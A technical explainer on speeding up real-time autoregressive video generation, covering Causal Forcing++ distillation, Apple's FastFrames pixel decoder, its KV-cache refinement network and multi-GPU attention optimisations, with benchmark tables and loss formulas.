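In the two-step version, the second denoising pass starts from a frame that is still five-sixths noise. The first latent frame of a clip always gets four steps, so the delay before the first frame is 0.27 seconds whether later frames get one, two or four. A footnote in the Causal Forcing++ paper gives this reason for the identical delays, which Chou and colleagues call unexplained. The 0.27-second figure excludes VAE decoding and comes from an A800, so its closeness to the 272 milliseconds Apple measured for a complete turn on a B200 is a coincidence.

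Zhao and colleagues compared their versions with earlier models on VBench and on the 100 action prompts. The speeds are for one A800, again without VAE decoding:

| Model | Latent frames per chunk | Steps | VBench total | Dynamic degree | VisionReward | Instruction following | FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 3 | 4 | 83.74 | 57 | 5.82 | 48 | 10.4 |
| Causal Forcing | 3 | 4 | 84.04 | 68 | 6.33 | 56 | 10.4 |
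| Causal Forcing++ | 1 | 4 | 84.10 | 71 | 6.80 | 47 | 8.7 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 1 | 2 | 84.14 | 64 | 6.66 | 51 | 14.1 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 1 | 1 | 83.35 | 66 | 5.41 | 38 | 20.7 |

The two-step version scores slightly higher than Causal Forcing on VBench and VisionReward, but it follows instructions less well and shows a little less motion. With only 100 prompts, the two models are best considered about equal. That is still a good result for a model with half the denoising steps and chunks a third the size.

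Using a single step lowers quality considerably more. The VisionReward score falls below Self Forcing's and instruction following drops from 51 to 38, although the amount of motion hardly changes. The model generates frames 47% faster by this measure, but the saving is smaller when VAE decoding and the cache update are included. Chou and colleagues found that dropping the second step reduced the latency of a full turn by only 15% and made visual quality significantly worse. They kept two steps and looked for other ways to reduce latency.

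### Five ways to prepare the student

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the preparation before DMD matters when each chunk is a single latent frame. They prepared the student in five ways and put each version through the same DMD stage. The table gives the VisionReward scores after DMD, and the cost of the preparation:

| Preparation before DMD | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | A800 GPU-hours |
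|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths from a bidirectional teacher (Self Forcing) | 1.99 | 2.83 | 3.68 | 5,000 |
| None beyond Teacher Forcing | 1.10 | 3.65 | 5.17 | – |
| Paths from a causal teacher (Causal Forcing) | 5.46 | 6.22 | 6.44 | 11,600 |
| DMD with a causal teacher | 4.87 | 6.11 | 6.31 | 2,900 |
| Consistency distillation (Causal Forcing++) | 5.41 | 6.66 | 6.80 | 2,900 |

Paths from a bidirectional teacher again led to almost motionless videos, with a dynamic degree of at most 2. The team used 80,000 videos this time, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the poor result in February. Both sets of poor results come from the same group, and they still conflict with Huang and colleagues' findings.

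The student with no further preparation nearly collapsed when generating in one step. DMD could refine a student that already worked in a few steps, but it couldn't train one to do so from scratch.

Consistency distillation beat recorded causal paths at two and four steps and nearly tied with them at one. The student that used recorded paths was always trained for four-step generation, which may have worsened its results at one and two steps. The three-quarters reduction in computing time is therefore better established than the gain in quality.

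DMD with a causal teacher is the most instructive of the failures, because DMD usually gives better images than consistency distillation. Its first frames were sharper, but the picture then drifted quickly and the camera lurched. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because DMD tends to concentrate on a narrow set of typical outputs. Nearly all of those outputs are good when the earlier frames are clean, but when errors in the earlier frames shift the whole set towards bad frames, few good ones remain. Consistency distillation produces a wider spread, so some of its outputs stay good after the same shift. Zhao and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and haven't tested it separately.

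### From Wan2.1-14B to FastFrames-L

For FastFrames-S, Apple froze the DiT from the published two-step checkpoint of Causal Forcing++ and trained only the pixel decoder and the KV refinement network around it. The small model therefore denoises video with the same parameters that Zhao and colleagues trained.

FastFrames-L needed a new DiT because the Causal Forcing++ experiments had produced students with only 1.3 billion parameters. Apple's team went back to the bidirectional Wan2.1-14B and followed the Causal Forcing++ recipe: they converted the model to autoregressive form, distilled it to a few denoising steps and then trained it with DMD. The model's Hugging Face page, Apple's *FastFrames-L*, has separate training sections for the two models, one starting from Causal Forcing++ and the other from Wan2.1-14B.

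Krea trained its earlier 14-billion-parameter model on a bidirectional teacher's paths, a step that Zhu and colleagues consider wrong. The model still scored about as well on VBench as FastFrames-L in Apple's tests. But it used chunks of three latent frames and four denoising steps, while FastFrames-L used one latent frame and two steps. The choice of teacher seems to matter less with Krea's larger chunks and additional steps.

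In the original recipe, the small student learned from a real-score network about ten times its size. FastFrames-L probably lacks that advantage, because the largest Wan2.1 model has 14 billion parameters. Unless Apple used a different model as the DMD teacher, FastFrames-L learned from one no larger than itself.

In Apple's paper, Chou and colleagues describe all three stages in a single sentence, without disclosing which videos and prompts they used, how many steps each stage took, or how many GPUs they needed and for how long. The GPU figures in the appendix apply only to the pixel decoder. They cite Causal Forcing++, which implies consistency distillation for the middle stage, but they don't confirm this or say whether the first latent frame gets four steps.

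If computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the small model's published computing times imply that consistency distillation at 14 billion parameters would take roughly 31,000 A800 GPU-hours with Zhao and colleagues' data and schedule, and recorded paths roughly 125,000. Apple may have used quite different amounts of data and training. Chou and colleagues didn't compare ways of training the 14-billion-parameter DiT, so their results can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the larger base model.

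## November 2026: Measuring the delay and replacing the image decoder

Before redesigning anything, Apple's team timed the two-step version of Causal Forcing++. Chou and colleagues ran it on a single B200 at 480p with a full KV cache. One turn took 271.8 milliseconds:

| Part of the turn | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the KV cache (one DiT pass) | 41.6 ms | 15% |
| Denoising (two DiT passes) | 83.2 ms | 31% |
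| Turning the latent frame into pixels (VAE decoder) | 147 ms | 54% |
| Whole turn | 271.8 ms | 100% |

The VAE decoder took as long as three and a half DiT passes, although it has only 73 million parameters to the DiT's 1.3 billion. Denoising, which most earlier work on distillation was meant to speed up, made up less than a third of the delay. The DiT in this test already used 16-bit numbers, compiled code and a fast attention routine, so a careless setup doesn't explain the result.

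### Why fewer denoising steps were not enough

If n is the number of denoising steps, the profile gives a simple formula:

latency = (n + 1) · 41.6 ms + 147 ms

The extra pass cleans the cache. Dropping the second step removes only one pass, which cuts the total by 15%, to 230 milliseconds. Even a model that needed no denoising would take 189 milliseconds, nearly four times Apple's limit of 50.

Splitting the stages across more GPUs would not have reduced the delay either. One GPU could decode latent frame 8 while another denoised latent frame 9, which would produce more frames per second, but each frame would still have to pass through both stages before anyone saw it. Chou and colleagues make this objection to earlier systems that used batching and pipelines to improve throughput without reducing the delay for each frame.

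At the original speed, 50 milliseconds is enough time for one DiT pass and almost nothing else. To keep two denoising steps, Apple's team had to speed up the DiT and make the decoder and cache update very fast.

The profile covers the smaller model, FastFrames-S, and the proportions are different for the 14-billion-parameter FastFrames-L. Both models use the same VAE decoder, but an unoptimised pass through the larger DiT takes 89.2 milliseconds. Three such passes plus VAE decoding would take about 415 milliseconds, with the decoder responsible for 35% of the total instead of 54%. Apple still had to replace the decoder, because 147 milliseconds is too long however fast everything else becomes.

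### Starting from the DiT's own features

Inside the small DiT, each token is a list of 1,536 numbers, called its features. The last layer, the head, reduces this list to the 64 numbers that describe the token's patch of the latent frame (2 × 2 positions with 16 numbers each). The VAE decoder then has to turn those 64 numbers into the token's 3,072 colour values in the finished video (16 × 16 pixels × 4 frames × 3 colours).

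Apple's pixel decoder takes the features from just before the head, so it has 24 times as many numbers to work with. Training never required the DiT to store picture detail in these features, and many of the numbers may be useless for decoding. But the whole network has already processed them, and every token has exchanged information with the rest of the frame and with earlier frames, so the decoder may have much less left to compute.

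Chou and colleagues got the idea from JiT, a 2026 image model by Tianhong Li and Kaiming He that denoises pixels directly, without a VAE. JiT makes sharp images even though only linear layers connect its transformer to the pixels. Apple's team therefore began with the simplest possible decoder, a single linear layer:

p = W · h + b

Here h is the list of 1,536 features, p is the list of 3,072 colour values, and W and b are the layer's learned parameters. The researchers kept the DiT frozen and trained the layer to reduce the squared difference between its video and the VAE decoder's. The results were blurred, but the scenes were easy to recognise. This was encouraging because a linear layer can do little more than add up fixed colour patterns, each scaled by one feature, so most of the information about the scene must already have been in the features.

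A single layer of this kind treats each token separately, so it can't use a neighbouring token to work out where an edge continues. The team made the decoder larger until the picture was sharp, and ended up with this sequence:

1. The decoder scales and shifts the features, with different amounts for each frame.
2. A linear layer mixes the 1,536 numbers of each token.
3. Three blocks refine the result. They follow the design of ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network from 2022.
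4. A final linear layer turns each token's 1,536 numbers into 3,072 colour values, and the program arranges these as a patch of video.

Each of the three blocks begins with a convolution, which computes a new value for a token from its old value and those of its neighbours. The neighbourhood is three tokens high, three wide and three latent frames long. It extends only backwards in time, as in Wan2.1's VAE decoder. The convolution is "depthwise", so it handles each of a token's 1,536 numbers, or channels, separately. A small two-layer network then mixes the channels within each token, expanding them to 6,144 and reducing them to 1,536 again. The block adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction.

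After three blocks, a token's colours can depend on a seven-by-seven area of tokens (112 by 112 pixels) and on the previous six latent frames. Relationships beyond this range have to come from the DiT's attention.

FastFrames still computes the latent frame, since the KV refinement network needs it to clean the cache.

### Why two networks of similar size differ so much in speed

The pixel decoder takes about 1 millisecond per latent frame and the VAE decoder takes 147, although they are similar in size, with 63.9 million and 73.3 million parameters respectively. The number of parameters determines how much memory a network occupies, but the amount of computation also depends on how often the network uses each parameter. A convolution uses each of its parameters once for every position in the grid.

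The VAE decoder enlarges its grid in stages and runs convolutions at every stage. By the end it works on four full frames of 480 by 832 pixels, or about 1.6 million positions. The pixel decoder stays on the grid of 30 by 52 tokens until its last layer, so it has 1,560 positions per latent frame, 1,024 times fewer.

The VAE decoder also uses dense convolutions, in which every output channel draws on every input channel. A dense 3 × 3 × 3 layer with 96 input and 96 output channels has only 27 × 96 × 96, or about 249,000, parameters, but at full resolution it needs about 400 billion multiplications. That is about four times as many as Apple's entire pixel decoder, which needs about 100 billion because it uses each of its 63.9 million parameters roughly once per token.

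Depthwise convolutions keep the parameter count low. A depthwise layer with 1,536 channels has about 41,000 parameters, while a dense layer of the same shape would have 63.7 million, almost as many as the complete pixel decoder.

Apple also timed the decoders at 720p and on the older H100. All times are in milliseconds per latent frame:

| Decoder | B200, 480p | B200, 720p | H100, 480p | H100, 720p |
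|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE decoder, one GPU | 147 | 327 | 175 | 408 |
| Pixel decoder of FastFrames-S, one GPU | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pixel decoder of FastFrames-L, eight GPUs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 720p frame has 2.3 times as many pixels as a 480p frame, and the VAE decoder takes 2.2 times as long on the B200, roughly as expected if the number of positions determines its running time. The pixel decoder accounts for a negligible part of the delay in every setting.

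The published speed-up of 147 times is imprecise because Chou and colleagues round the pixel decoder's time to a whole millisecond. The real factor could be anywhere between about 100 and 300. This makes no practical difference, since further improvements to the decoder could save at most about a millisecond.

### Training the decoder to copy the VAE

The pixel decoder first learned to imitate the VAE decoder. Apple's team had the frozen DiT generate videos from text prompts in VidProM, the collection also used by the Self Forcing and Causal Forcing projects. For each video, they stored the DiT's features as the input and the VAE decoder's output as the target. This stage needed no real videos or human labels.

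The loss has five terms:

L_rec = 0.5 · L₁ + 5 · L_MSE + 0.05 · L_grad + 0.05 · L_temp + 0.5 · L_motion

Let y be the VAE decoder's video and ŷ the pixel decoder's, with colour values between −1 and 1. The symbol Δ stands for the difference between neighbouring values, either across the picture (Δ_w), down it (Δ_h) or from one frame to the next (Δ_t). The terms are then:

- L₁ = average of |ŷ − y|
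- L_MSE = average of (ŷ − y)²
- L_grad = average of |Δ_h ŷ − Δ_h y| + average of |Δ_w ŷ − Δ_w y|
- L_temp = average of |Δ_t ŷ − Δ_t y|
- L_motion = average of (1 + 10 · |Δ_t y|) · |ŷ − y|

In the last term, the program averages the differences over the three colours before multiplying them.

L₁ and L_MSE both compare the videos pixel by pixel. With the chosen weights, they contribute equally when the error is 0.1, or 5% of the full range. Because L_MSE squares the error, it dominates above that point and L₁ dominates below it. L₁ therefore still provides a training signal for improving the decoder after the obvious mistakes are gone.

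L_grad compares the differences between neighbouring pixels with those in the original. This penalises blurred edges, which can be close to the right colour everywhere but change much more gradually than the original. It also penalises visible seams between patches, which could otherwise appear because the last layer colours each patch separately. L_temp compares changes over time in the same way, which discourages flicker.

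L_motion gives more weight to errors where the VAE decoder's video is moving. Suppose the pixel decoder is wrong by 0.1 at two pixels, one in a still background and one on a moving hand, where the colour changes by 0.3 from frame to frame. The factor in brackets is 1 for the background and 4 for the hand. The weighted sum of L₁, L_MSE and L_motion is then 0.15 for the background pixel and 0.30 for the hand pixel. Without such a term, a decoder could achieve a low loss on many videos by copying the still parts well, because they cover most of the picture.

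The decoder takes little compute to run, but training it took a fair amount. The team had the model generate videos 150,000 times and updated the decoder four times after each. The job took about a week on 32 B200s, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours. By comparison, consistency distillation in the Causal Forcing++ recipe took 2,900 hours on the much slower A800.

PSNR and SSIM, two standard measures of similarity to a target picture, were still rising slowly when the team stopped. Chou and colleagues give no values for either, so the remaining gap between the two decoders is unknown. Their direct evidence is a side-by-side comparison of sample frames, in which the pixel decoder reproduces hair and raindrops that the single linear layer smeared.

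### A second stage with real videos

A decoder trained only to copy the VAE can at best match it, including its faults. Wan2.1's VAE reduces 3,072 colour values to 64 numbers, which easily loses fine texture. Apple's team therefore added a short adversarial training stage, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real videos from generated ones while the decoder learns to make its output harder to distinguish from real video.

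Apple replaced the VAE decoder with a pixel decoder for speed, but the change also made adversarial training practical. Adversarial training compares finished pixels, so it requires computing gradients through the decoder. For one 81-frame video at 480p, updating the VAE decoder takes about 68 gigabytes of GPU memory, even when the training program recomputes intermediate results to save memory. Updating the pixel decoder takes about 5 gigabytes.

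The team built the discriminator on the small version of DINOv3, an image network from Meta that learned general visual features without labels. They froze DINOv3 and attached two small classifiers, or heads, to each of its 4th, 8th and 12th layers. One head in each pair scores single frames. The other also receives the change in each patch since the previous frame, so it can detect flicker and unnatural movement. The real examples came from 10,000 videos that Apple collected internally.

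Each head gives a patch a score, with higher scores for patches that look more real. In the simplest form of adversarial training, the discriminator judges each example on its own. Apple used a relativistic loss, in which only the difference between a real and a generated example counts. If D_h(y) is the score that head h gives a real crop and D_h(ŷ) the score for a generated one, the discriminator minimises

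L_D = average over heads and patches of [softplus(D_h(ŷ) − D_h(y)) + 0.01 · (D_h(y) + D_h(ŷ))²] + 0.25 · (R₁ + R₂)

where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. The first term is small when the real crop scores well above the generated one.

The other terms constrain the discriminator's scores. The first term depends only on the difference between two scores, so both could drift upwards together without changing it. The squared sum keeps them near zero. R₁ and R₂ penalise scores that change sharply when the input hardly changes, because a discriminator with very steep responses would give the decoder large and erratic corrections. To estimate R₁ and R₂, the program adds a little random noise to the colours in a quarter of the real and generated clips and measures how much the scores change.

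The decoder minimises the reverse comparison:

L_adv = average over heads and patches of softplus(−[D_h(ŷ) − D_h(y)])

with the real crop's score treated as a constant. Suppose a real patch scores 1.5 and a generated one 0.5. The discriminator's comparison term is softplus(−1) = 0.31 and the decoder's is softplus(1) = 1.31. If the decoder improves until its patch also scores 1.5, both terms become 0.69 and the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

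The adversarial loss can make a picture look more real, but the decoder has to learn what the picture should contain from the reconstruction loss, which continues throughout this stage, because the real videos don't show the scenes in the prompts. Apple's team capped the adversarial correction relative to the reconstruction correction to keep training stable. This second stage took a few hours on eight B200s, with 5,000 generated videos per GPU.

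The team tried to train the DiT along with the decoder at a low learning rate, but training became unstable, so they left the DiT frozen and only the decoder learned from the real videos. Chou and colleagues credit "end-to-end adversarial training in pixel space" for the slightly higher visual quality of FastFrames-S compared with Causal Forcing++. This explanation is plausible, since the two models denoise with identical parameters, but nobody has tested it separately. The team also replaced the cache update in FastFrames-S, and they don't give a score for a version without the adversarial stage.

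### Other attempts at a fast decoder

Developers had been building smaller replacements for VAE decoders since at least 2023, when Ollin Boer Bohan released one for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A later version for video, *TAEHV*, decodes 61 frames of 512 by 320 pixels in about half a second on an Nvidia GH200 processor, compared with two to three seconds for the full decoder of Tencent's HunyuanVideo. *TAEHV* uses less than half a gigabyte of memory, while the full decoder uses at least 6 gigabytes. Boer Bohan (2025), in *TAEHV*, warns that the output is usually blurrier and has more visible defects, and reports judging quality mostly by eye. A version for Wan2.2, Alibaba's successor to Wan2.1, has 11.4 million parameters, according to YiYiXu's *taew2_2*.

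Chou and colleagues report that such decoders run up to four times faster, with some loss of quality. A fourfold speedup would cut Wan2.1's decoding time to about 37 milliseconds, which would still be three-quarters of Apple's limit, not counting the time the DiT takes.

Replacing the decoder is now less likely to reduce quality. *Flash-VAED* (February 2026) describes a faster decoder for Wan2.1's latent frames that made Self Forcing 27% faster overall. Its scores on VBench-2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed close to the original decoder's in every category. In the same comparison, another small decoder, LightVAE, damaged some videos too badly for them to be usable. *A Mesh to Remember* (November 2026) introduces FastVAE, a decoder for Wan2.2. The largest of its four sizes has a higher PSNR than the original decoder at every resolution tested.

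Like the VAE, the decoders in these projects turn any latent frame into a picture, whereas Apple's only reads the features of one particular DiT. That narrower task probably accounts for much of the extra speed, but the designs overlap. *A Mesh to Remember* also describes FlashDecoder, which turns tokens into pixels in a single 16-fold enlargement, much like the last layer of Apple's decoder. FastVAE enlarges the picture in three stages.

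Chou and colleagues compare their pixel decoder only with the original VAE decoder and the single linear layer. Testing it against Flash-VAED with the same DiT and prompts would show how much of the benefit depends on using the DiT's features.

### A separate decoder for every model

Models that share a latent space can share a VAE decoder, so Wan2.1's works with both the 1.3-billion-parameter model and the 14-billion-parameter one. The pixel decoder depends on the DiT's features, which can differ between two models even when their latent frames are similar, so Apple's team had to train a decoder for each model. If someone fine-tuned FastFrames-L to produce a particular drawing style, small changes to the DiT might leave the decoder usable, but larger ones would require more decoder training. A conventional decoder such as TAEHV would need no change as long as the latent space stayed the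 same.

The pixel decoder also can't turn an existing picture or video into latent frames, so a system that takes in images still needs the VAE's encoder. This doesn't affect plain text-to-video generation, but the system in *A Mesh to Remember* encodes a rough guide video for every chunk, so FastVAE includes a faster encoder as well.

The published description of FastFrames-L's decoder is incomplete. The width of 1,536 is for the small model, and the layer sizes at that width add up to the published total of 63.87 million parameters. Tokens in Wan2.1-14B have 5,120 numbers each. The decoder would have about 670 million parameters if Apple kept the same design at the full width, or about 69 million if the first linear layer narrows the features to 1,536. Chou and colleagues don't specify which design they chose, and they give only one set of figures for training compute, without separating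 the two models. Training a new decoder for a model as large as FastFrames-L may therefore not match the reported week on 32 B200s.

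## November 2026: A cheaper memory update and faster computation

With the pixel decoder in place, FastFrames-L would still need about 269 milliseconds per turn on one B200. Nearly all of that time goes into three DiT passes of 89.2 milliseconds each. Two of them denoise the new latent frame, and the third only cleans the KV cache.

### Why the cache needs an extra pass

Each DiT block has a cache with a slot for every latent frame in the window. Whenever the DiT runs on a frame, each block overwrites that frame's slot with the new keys and values. After denoising, the slot therefore contains the keys and values from the last denoising pass, whose input was a noisy frame.

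In FastFrames-S, which uses the DiT from the two-step version of Causal Forcing++, that frame is still five-sixths noise. If a latent number should be 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, the DiT receives 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × (−0.4) = −0.2. Even if the DiT predicts 0.8 exactly, the keys and values in the cache come from the −0.2.

The extra pass in earlier models runs on the finished frame, with the time input set to zero noise. It overwrites the slot, and the program discards the DiT's output. The model has to read the slot to generate the next frame, so it can't start that frame until the pass is complete.

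Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) discuss the computation this pass requires in their paper on *Causal-rCM*, a training recipe from Tsinghua University and Nvidia. Language models don't need the pass, since their input tokens contain no noise. In a 50-step video model it was one pass in 51, so few people had reason to care about it. With four steps it is one in five, and with two steps one in three.

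### Leaving the pass out

Apple's team first tested whether the model needed a clean cache. When they simply removed the extra pass, objects changed as the video went on. They then trained the model to work with the noisy cache, but the results were still visibly flawed. In one example the clothing had defects, and in another the person's face changed over time and the fingers were malformed.

As evidence, Chou and colleagues show frames from sample videos. They give no VBench scores for either version, so it isn't clear how often such faults occur.

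Zheng and colleagues do give scores for a similar comparison. They trained several students from the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, some with the clean pass and some without. The speeds are for one H100 and include VAE decoding:

| Latent frames per chunk | Denoising steps | Clean pass | VBench total | Quality | Agreement with prompt | FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 84.63 | 85.46 | 81.31 | 12.2 |
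| 1 | 2 | No | 83.11 | 83.55 | 81.37 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 84.63 | 85.54 | 81.01 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 84.30 | 85.04 | 81.36 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 84.24 | 84.96 | 81.36 | 25.6 |

Removing the clean pass made almost no difference with three latent frames per chunk, but with one, as in FastFrames, the total score fell by 1.5 points, all from picture quality. Zheng and colleagues suggest that three neighbouring frames contain much of the same information, so noise rarely destroys all of it, while in a single frame the noise directly damages fine detail. Some of the difference may come from training, because the single-frame student without the clean pass had half as many DMD iterations and its second step started from a less noisy frame.

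The student in the third row, with one denoising step and a clean cache, ran as fast as the two-step student with a noisy cache and scored higher. By this measure, dropping a denoising step is better than dropping the clean-cache pass. But Apple's team had found one-step videos from Causal Forcing++ significantly worse, so they wanted to keep both steps and the clean cache.

Some researchers use noisy caches on purpose. *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* (2026) describes a model that adds noise to a half-finished frame before caching its keys and values, to imitate the teacher's denoising path. Zheng and colleagues say the noise may also help in long videos by hiding small defects that would otherwise build up, while keeping the broad movement recognisable.

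A system from Meta, described in *In-Flight KV Cache with Clean Anchors for Faster Autoregressive Video Diffusion* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), relies even more heavily on noisy caches. Each of four GPUs handles one denoising step, and a chunk at a given step attends to earlier chunks as they were at the same step. A new chunk can therefore start before the previous one is finished. With this noisy history alone, the videos flickered so badly that VBench couldn't compute its flicker score. This flicker is more extreme than anything Apple's team would have seen, because Meta's cache for the first step comes from almost pure noise.

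Meta addressed this by generating every tenth latent frame in advance and caching clean keys and values for those "anchors". The method scored 83.8 on VBench for 20-second videos, compared with 80.5 for Self Forcing. But the chunk with latent frames 6 to 8 uses anchors at positions 0, 10 and 20. A steering command that arrives during that chunk comes too late to change the anchors at 10 and 20, so the method suits long videos from a fixed prompt better than live control.

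Another option is to keep the clean pass but reduce the computation it needs. *ScoutCache* (2026) does this by running only selected tokens through the DiT, without changing the model's parameters. Apple's team instead replaced the pass with a separate small network.

### The KV refinement network

The network has a feature extractor, which runs once per latent frame, and a repair head for each DiT block. The published sizes are for the smaller model, FastFrames-S.

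The feature extractor takes the finished latent frame as input. The DiT's frozen first layer turns this frame into 1,560 tokens of 1,536 numbers each. The extractor narrows each token to 768 numbers and passes the tokens through four small transformer blocks, which Apple's team trained from scratch. In these blocks, tokens attend only to tokens in the same frame. The output, h, is a description of the clean frame that all the repair heads share.

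Each repair head combines h with the noisy keys K and values V from its own DiT block and predicts a correction for each:

K̂ = K + ΔK

V̂ = V + ΔV

The head also rescales the corrected keys to a standard length and multiplies each value channel by a learned factor. The corrected keys and values then replace the noisy ones in the slot. All the corrections are zero at the start of training, so the network initially leaves the noisy cache unchanged and only has to learn improvements.

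Running the extractor takes much less computation than a DiT pass. In the small model, a DiT pass compares the frame's 1,560 queries with all 32,760 cached tokens in each of 30 blocks. The extractor compares 1,560 tokens with one another in four blocks, so it makes about 160 times fewer comparisons.

In a real clean pass, the tokens attend to the earlier frames before they reach the deeper blocks, so the clean keys and values there depend on those frames. The refinement network does not take the earlier frames as input. It can get this information only through the noisy keys and values, which the DiT computed with the full cache available. That is probably a good reason to correct the noisy entries rather than predict clean ones from the finished frame alone.

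During training, the DiT stays frozen and performs the original clean pass to supply the target keys and values, K* and V*. The first of two losses compares the corrected lists with the targets directly, by direction and by relative error. For the values, these are

cosine distance = 1 − (V̂ · V*) / (‖V̂‖ · ‖V*‖)

relative error = ‖V̂ − V*‖ / ‖V*‖

Suppose the target is (3, 4) and the network produces (6, 8). The cosine distance is 0 because both lists point the same way, but the relative error is 1 because each number is twice as large as it should be. The team gave errors in the values about three times as much weight as errors in the keys because they had found that corrupted values caused most of the damage. This agrees with measurements by Margaryan and colleagues, in which noise changed values far more than keys.

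The second loss, which is the main one, measures the effect of the remaining errors on later frames. The training program takes the queries Q of those frames and compares

Attention(Q, K̂, V̂) with Attention(Q, K*, V*)

For example, suppose two cached tokens both have an error of 0.2 in their values. If a later token gives the first a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, the errors change the later token's result by 0.18 and 0.02. The network therefore learns to be most accurate on the tokens that later frames weight most heavily.

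The first latent frame of a video still gets the full DiT pass. Chou and colleagues describe it as a clean anchor. The attention sink comes from the start of the video, so a poor correction there could affect everything that follows. The full pass adds latency only to the first turn.

The refinement network in FastFrames-L takes about 6 milliseconds on one B200 and 3 milliseconds on eight. In FastFrames-S, it takes about 2 milliseconds on one B200. Chou and colleagues describe this as roughly 12 times faster than the clean pass for the large model and 20 times faster for the small one, but the two factors seem to use different baselines. The factor of 12 is consistent with a comparison to the large DiT after Apple's other optimisations, while the factor of 20 is consistent with a comparison to the small DiT before them.

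Chou and colleagues report that videos made with the network are about as good as those made with the full pass. Their published scores are for complete models whose decoder also changed, so they don't isolate the effect of the new cache update. It is also unclear how well the training method works for long videos. The targets are "teacher-forced", which suggests that the network learned from frames whose past the DiT had properly cleaned. In use, every frame builds on a past that the network itself has repaired. Self Forcing was meant to remove a similar mismatch between training and use. The paper's side-by-side comparisons with earlier models show frames at 0 and 5 seconds, which is too early to rule out a slow drift.

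### What 32,760 stored tokens take up

The cache holds up to 21 latent frames, or about five seconds of video. Once full, it works as a rolling window like the one in *ReelCache* (2026).

Even five seconds take up a lot of memory, because every DiT block stores a key and a value for every token. In the small model, with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), the cache needs

32,760 tokens × 30 blocks × 2 lists × 1,536 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 6.0 gigabytes

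The model's 1.3 billion parameters take up only about 2.6 gigabytes at the same precision. FastFrames-L must have a much larger cache, since its tokens are more than three times as wide. Krea's model, which has the same base and was trained on clips of the same length, used up to 25 gigabytes for its cache, and FastFrames-L probably needs about as much. Its parameters take up another 29 gigabytes.

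A longer memory would also slow the model down. Extending the window to ten seconds would double the size of the cache and almost double the number of comparisons between queries and keys.

Several research groups are trying to shrink these caches. *Flow caching for autoregressive video generation* (2026) reports large savings from compression with little loss of quality. It also reports that the cache helps keep subjects and backgrounds consistent, so careless compression could make them less consistent. Chou and colleagues left the cache at full size because they considered most such methods specific to one model.

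### Making each DiT pass faster

Once the decoder and the cache update were fast, the two denoising passes took up almost the whole turn. Apple's team reorganised the work so that the GPU spent less time repeating calculations, moving data and waiting for instructions. The DiT kept the same size and parameters.

The program now reserves memory for the KV cache once and writes new entries directly into their slots. It also calculates some quantities in advance and reuses them, such as the tables for rotary position embedding, which marks a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. It can also store the inputs that depend on the prompt, because they stay the same throughout the video, and those that indicate the noise level to the DiT, because every frame after the first goes through the same noise levels.

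Another change concerns the queries, keys and values. A block normally computes them from a token's features h by multiplying h by three separate matrices. Placing the matrices side by side gives the same numbers in a single multiplication:

[Q K V] = h · [W_Q W_K W_V]

The GPU then reads h once instead of three times and runs one large job instead of three smaller ones, which usually makes better use of its processors.

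A GPU has many processors that work in parallel, and attention programs usually give each one a group of queries. A single latent frame has only 1,560 queries, too few to use the whole GPU, but each query must be compared with 32,760 keys. Apple's team therefore split the keys into five segments of 6,552 and processed the segments at the same time.

The softmax complicates this, because its weights have to add up to one over the whole list rather than within each segment. The solution is to keep the sum of the unscaled weights for each segment. If segment s has a sum L_s and an attention result o_s, the result for the whole list is

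o = (L₁·o₁ + … + L₅·o₅) / (L₁ + … + L₅)

For example, suppose a short segment has unscaled weights of 1 and 3 for the values 0.2 and 0.6, so its weights sum to 4 and its result is 0.5. A second segment has weights of 1 and 1 for the values 0.8 and 1.0, so its weights sum to 2 and its result is 0.9. The combined result is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9) / 6 ≈ 0.63, the same as calculating over all four values at once. Chou and colleagues report that the split reduced latency by 13%.

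The last change is the use of CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software that lets the program record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it with a single instruction. A DiT pass consists of many small operations, and the computer's main processor normally has to launch each one. The recording depends on fixed memory locations, so it works well with a cache whose slots never move.

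Together, these changes cut the time for a pass through the small DiT from 41.6 milliseconds to 16.4, but for the 14-billion-parameter DiT only from 89.2 to 75.6. The large model gained less even in absolute terms, 13.6 milliseconds compared with 25.2. Chou and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is probably because each operation in the large model takes longer, so the main processor has time to prepare the next one while the GPU is still busy. There would then have been less idle time to remove, and most of the remaining time would be spent on arithmetic.

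### Dividing one frame among eight GPUs

The only remaining way to reduce FastFrames-L's delay substantially without changing the DiT was to divide that arithmetic among several GPUs. The GPUs have to work on the same frame, since frame 9 can't start until frame 8 is finished, and they have to exchange intermediate results many times during each pass. The team tried five ways of dividing the work, including splitting the attention heads (the parallel sets of comparisons in each block) and splitting the cache. Only context parallelism saved enough computation time to make up for the time spent on communication.

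Context parallelism splits the new frame's 1,560 tokens evenly across the eight GPUs, and each GPU computes the attention and feed-forward layers for its 195 tokens. Each token must still attend to the rest of the frame, so the GPUs exchange their newly computed keys and values once per block. Every GPU already has the older cache entries, so the exchange involves at most one twenty-first of a full cache.

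The disadvantage is that every GPU needs its own copy of the cache and the parameters, so using eight GPUs doesn't reduce the memory needed on each. Zheng and colleagues use a different form of context parallelism, called Ulysses. Before attention, the GPUs redistribute the data so that each has all the tokens but only some of the attention heads, and afterwards they return it to its original arrangement. Each GPU then stores only the part of the cache for its own heads, but the GPUs have to exchange data twice in every block.

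To keep the exchanges short, Apple's team used NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and set aside memory that all eight GPUs can access directly. They also built the exchanges into the CUDA graphs, so the exchanges need no work from the main processor during a pass.

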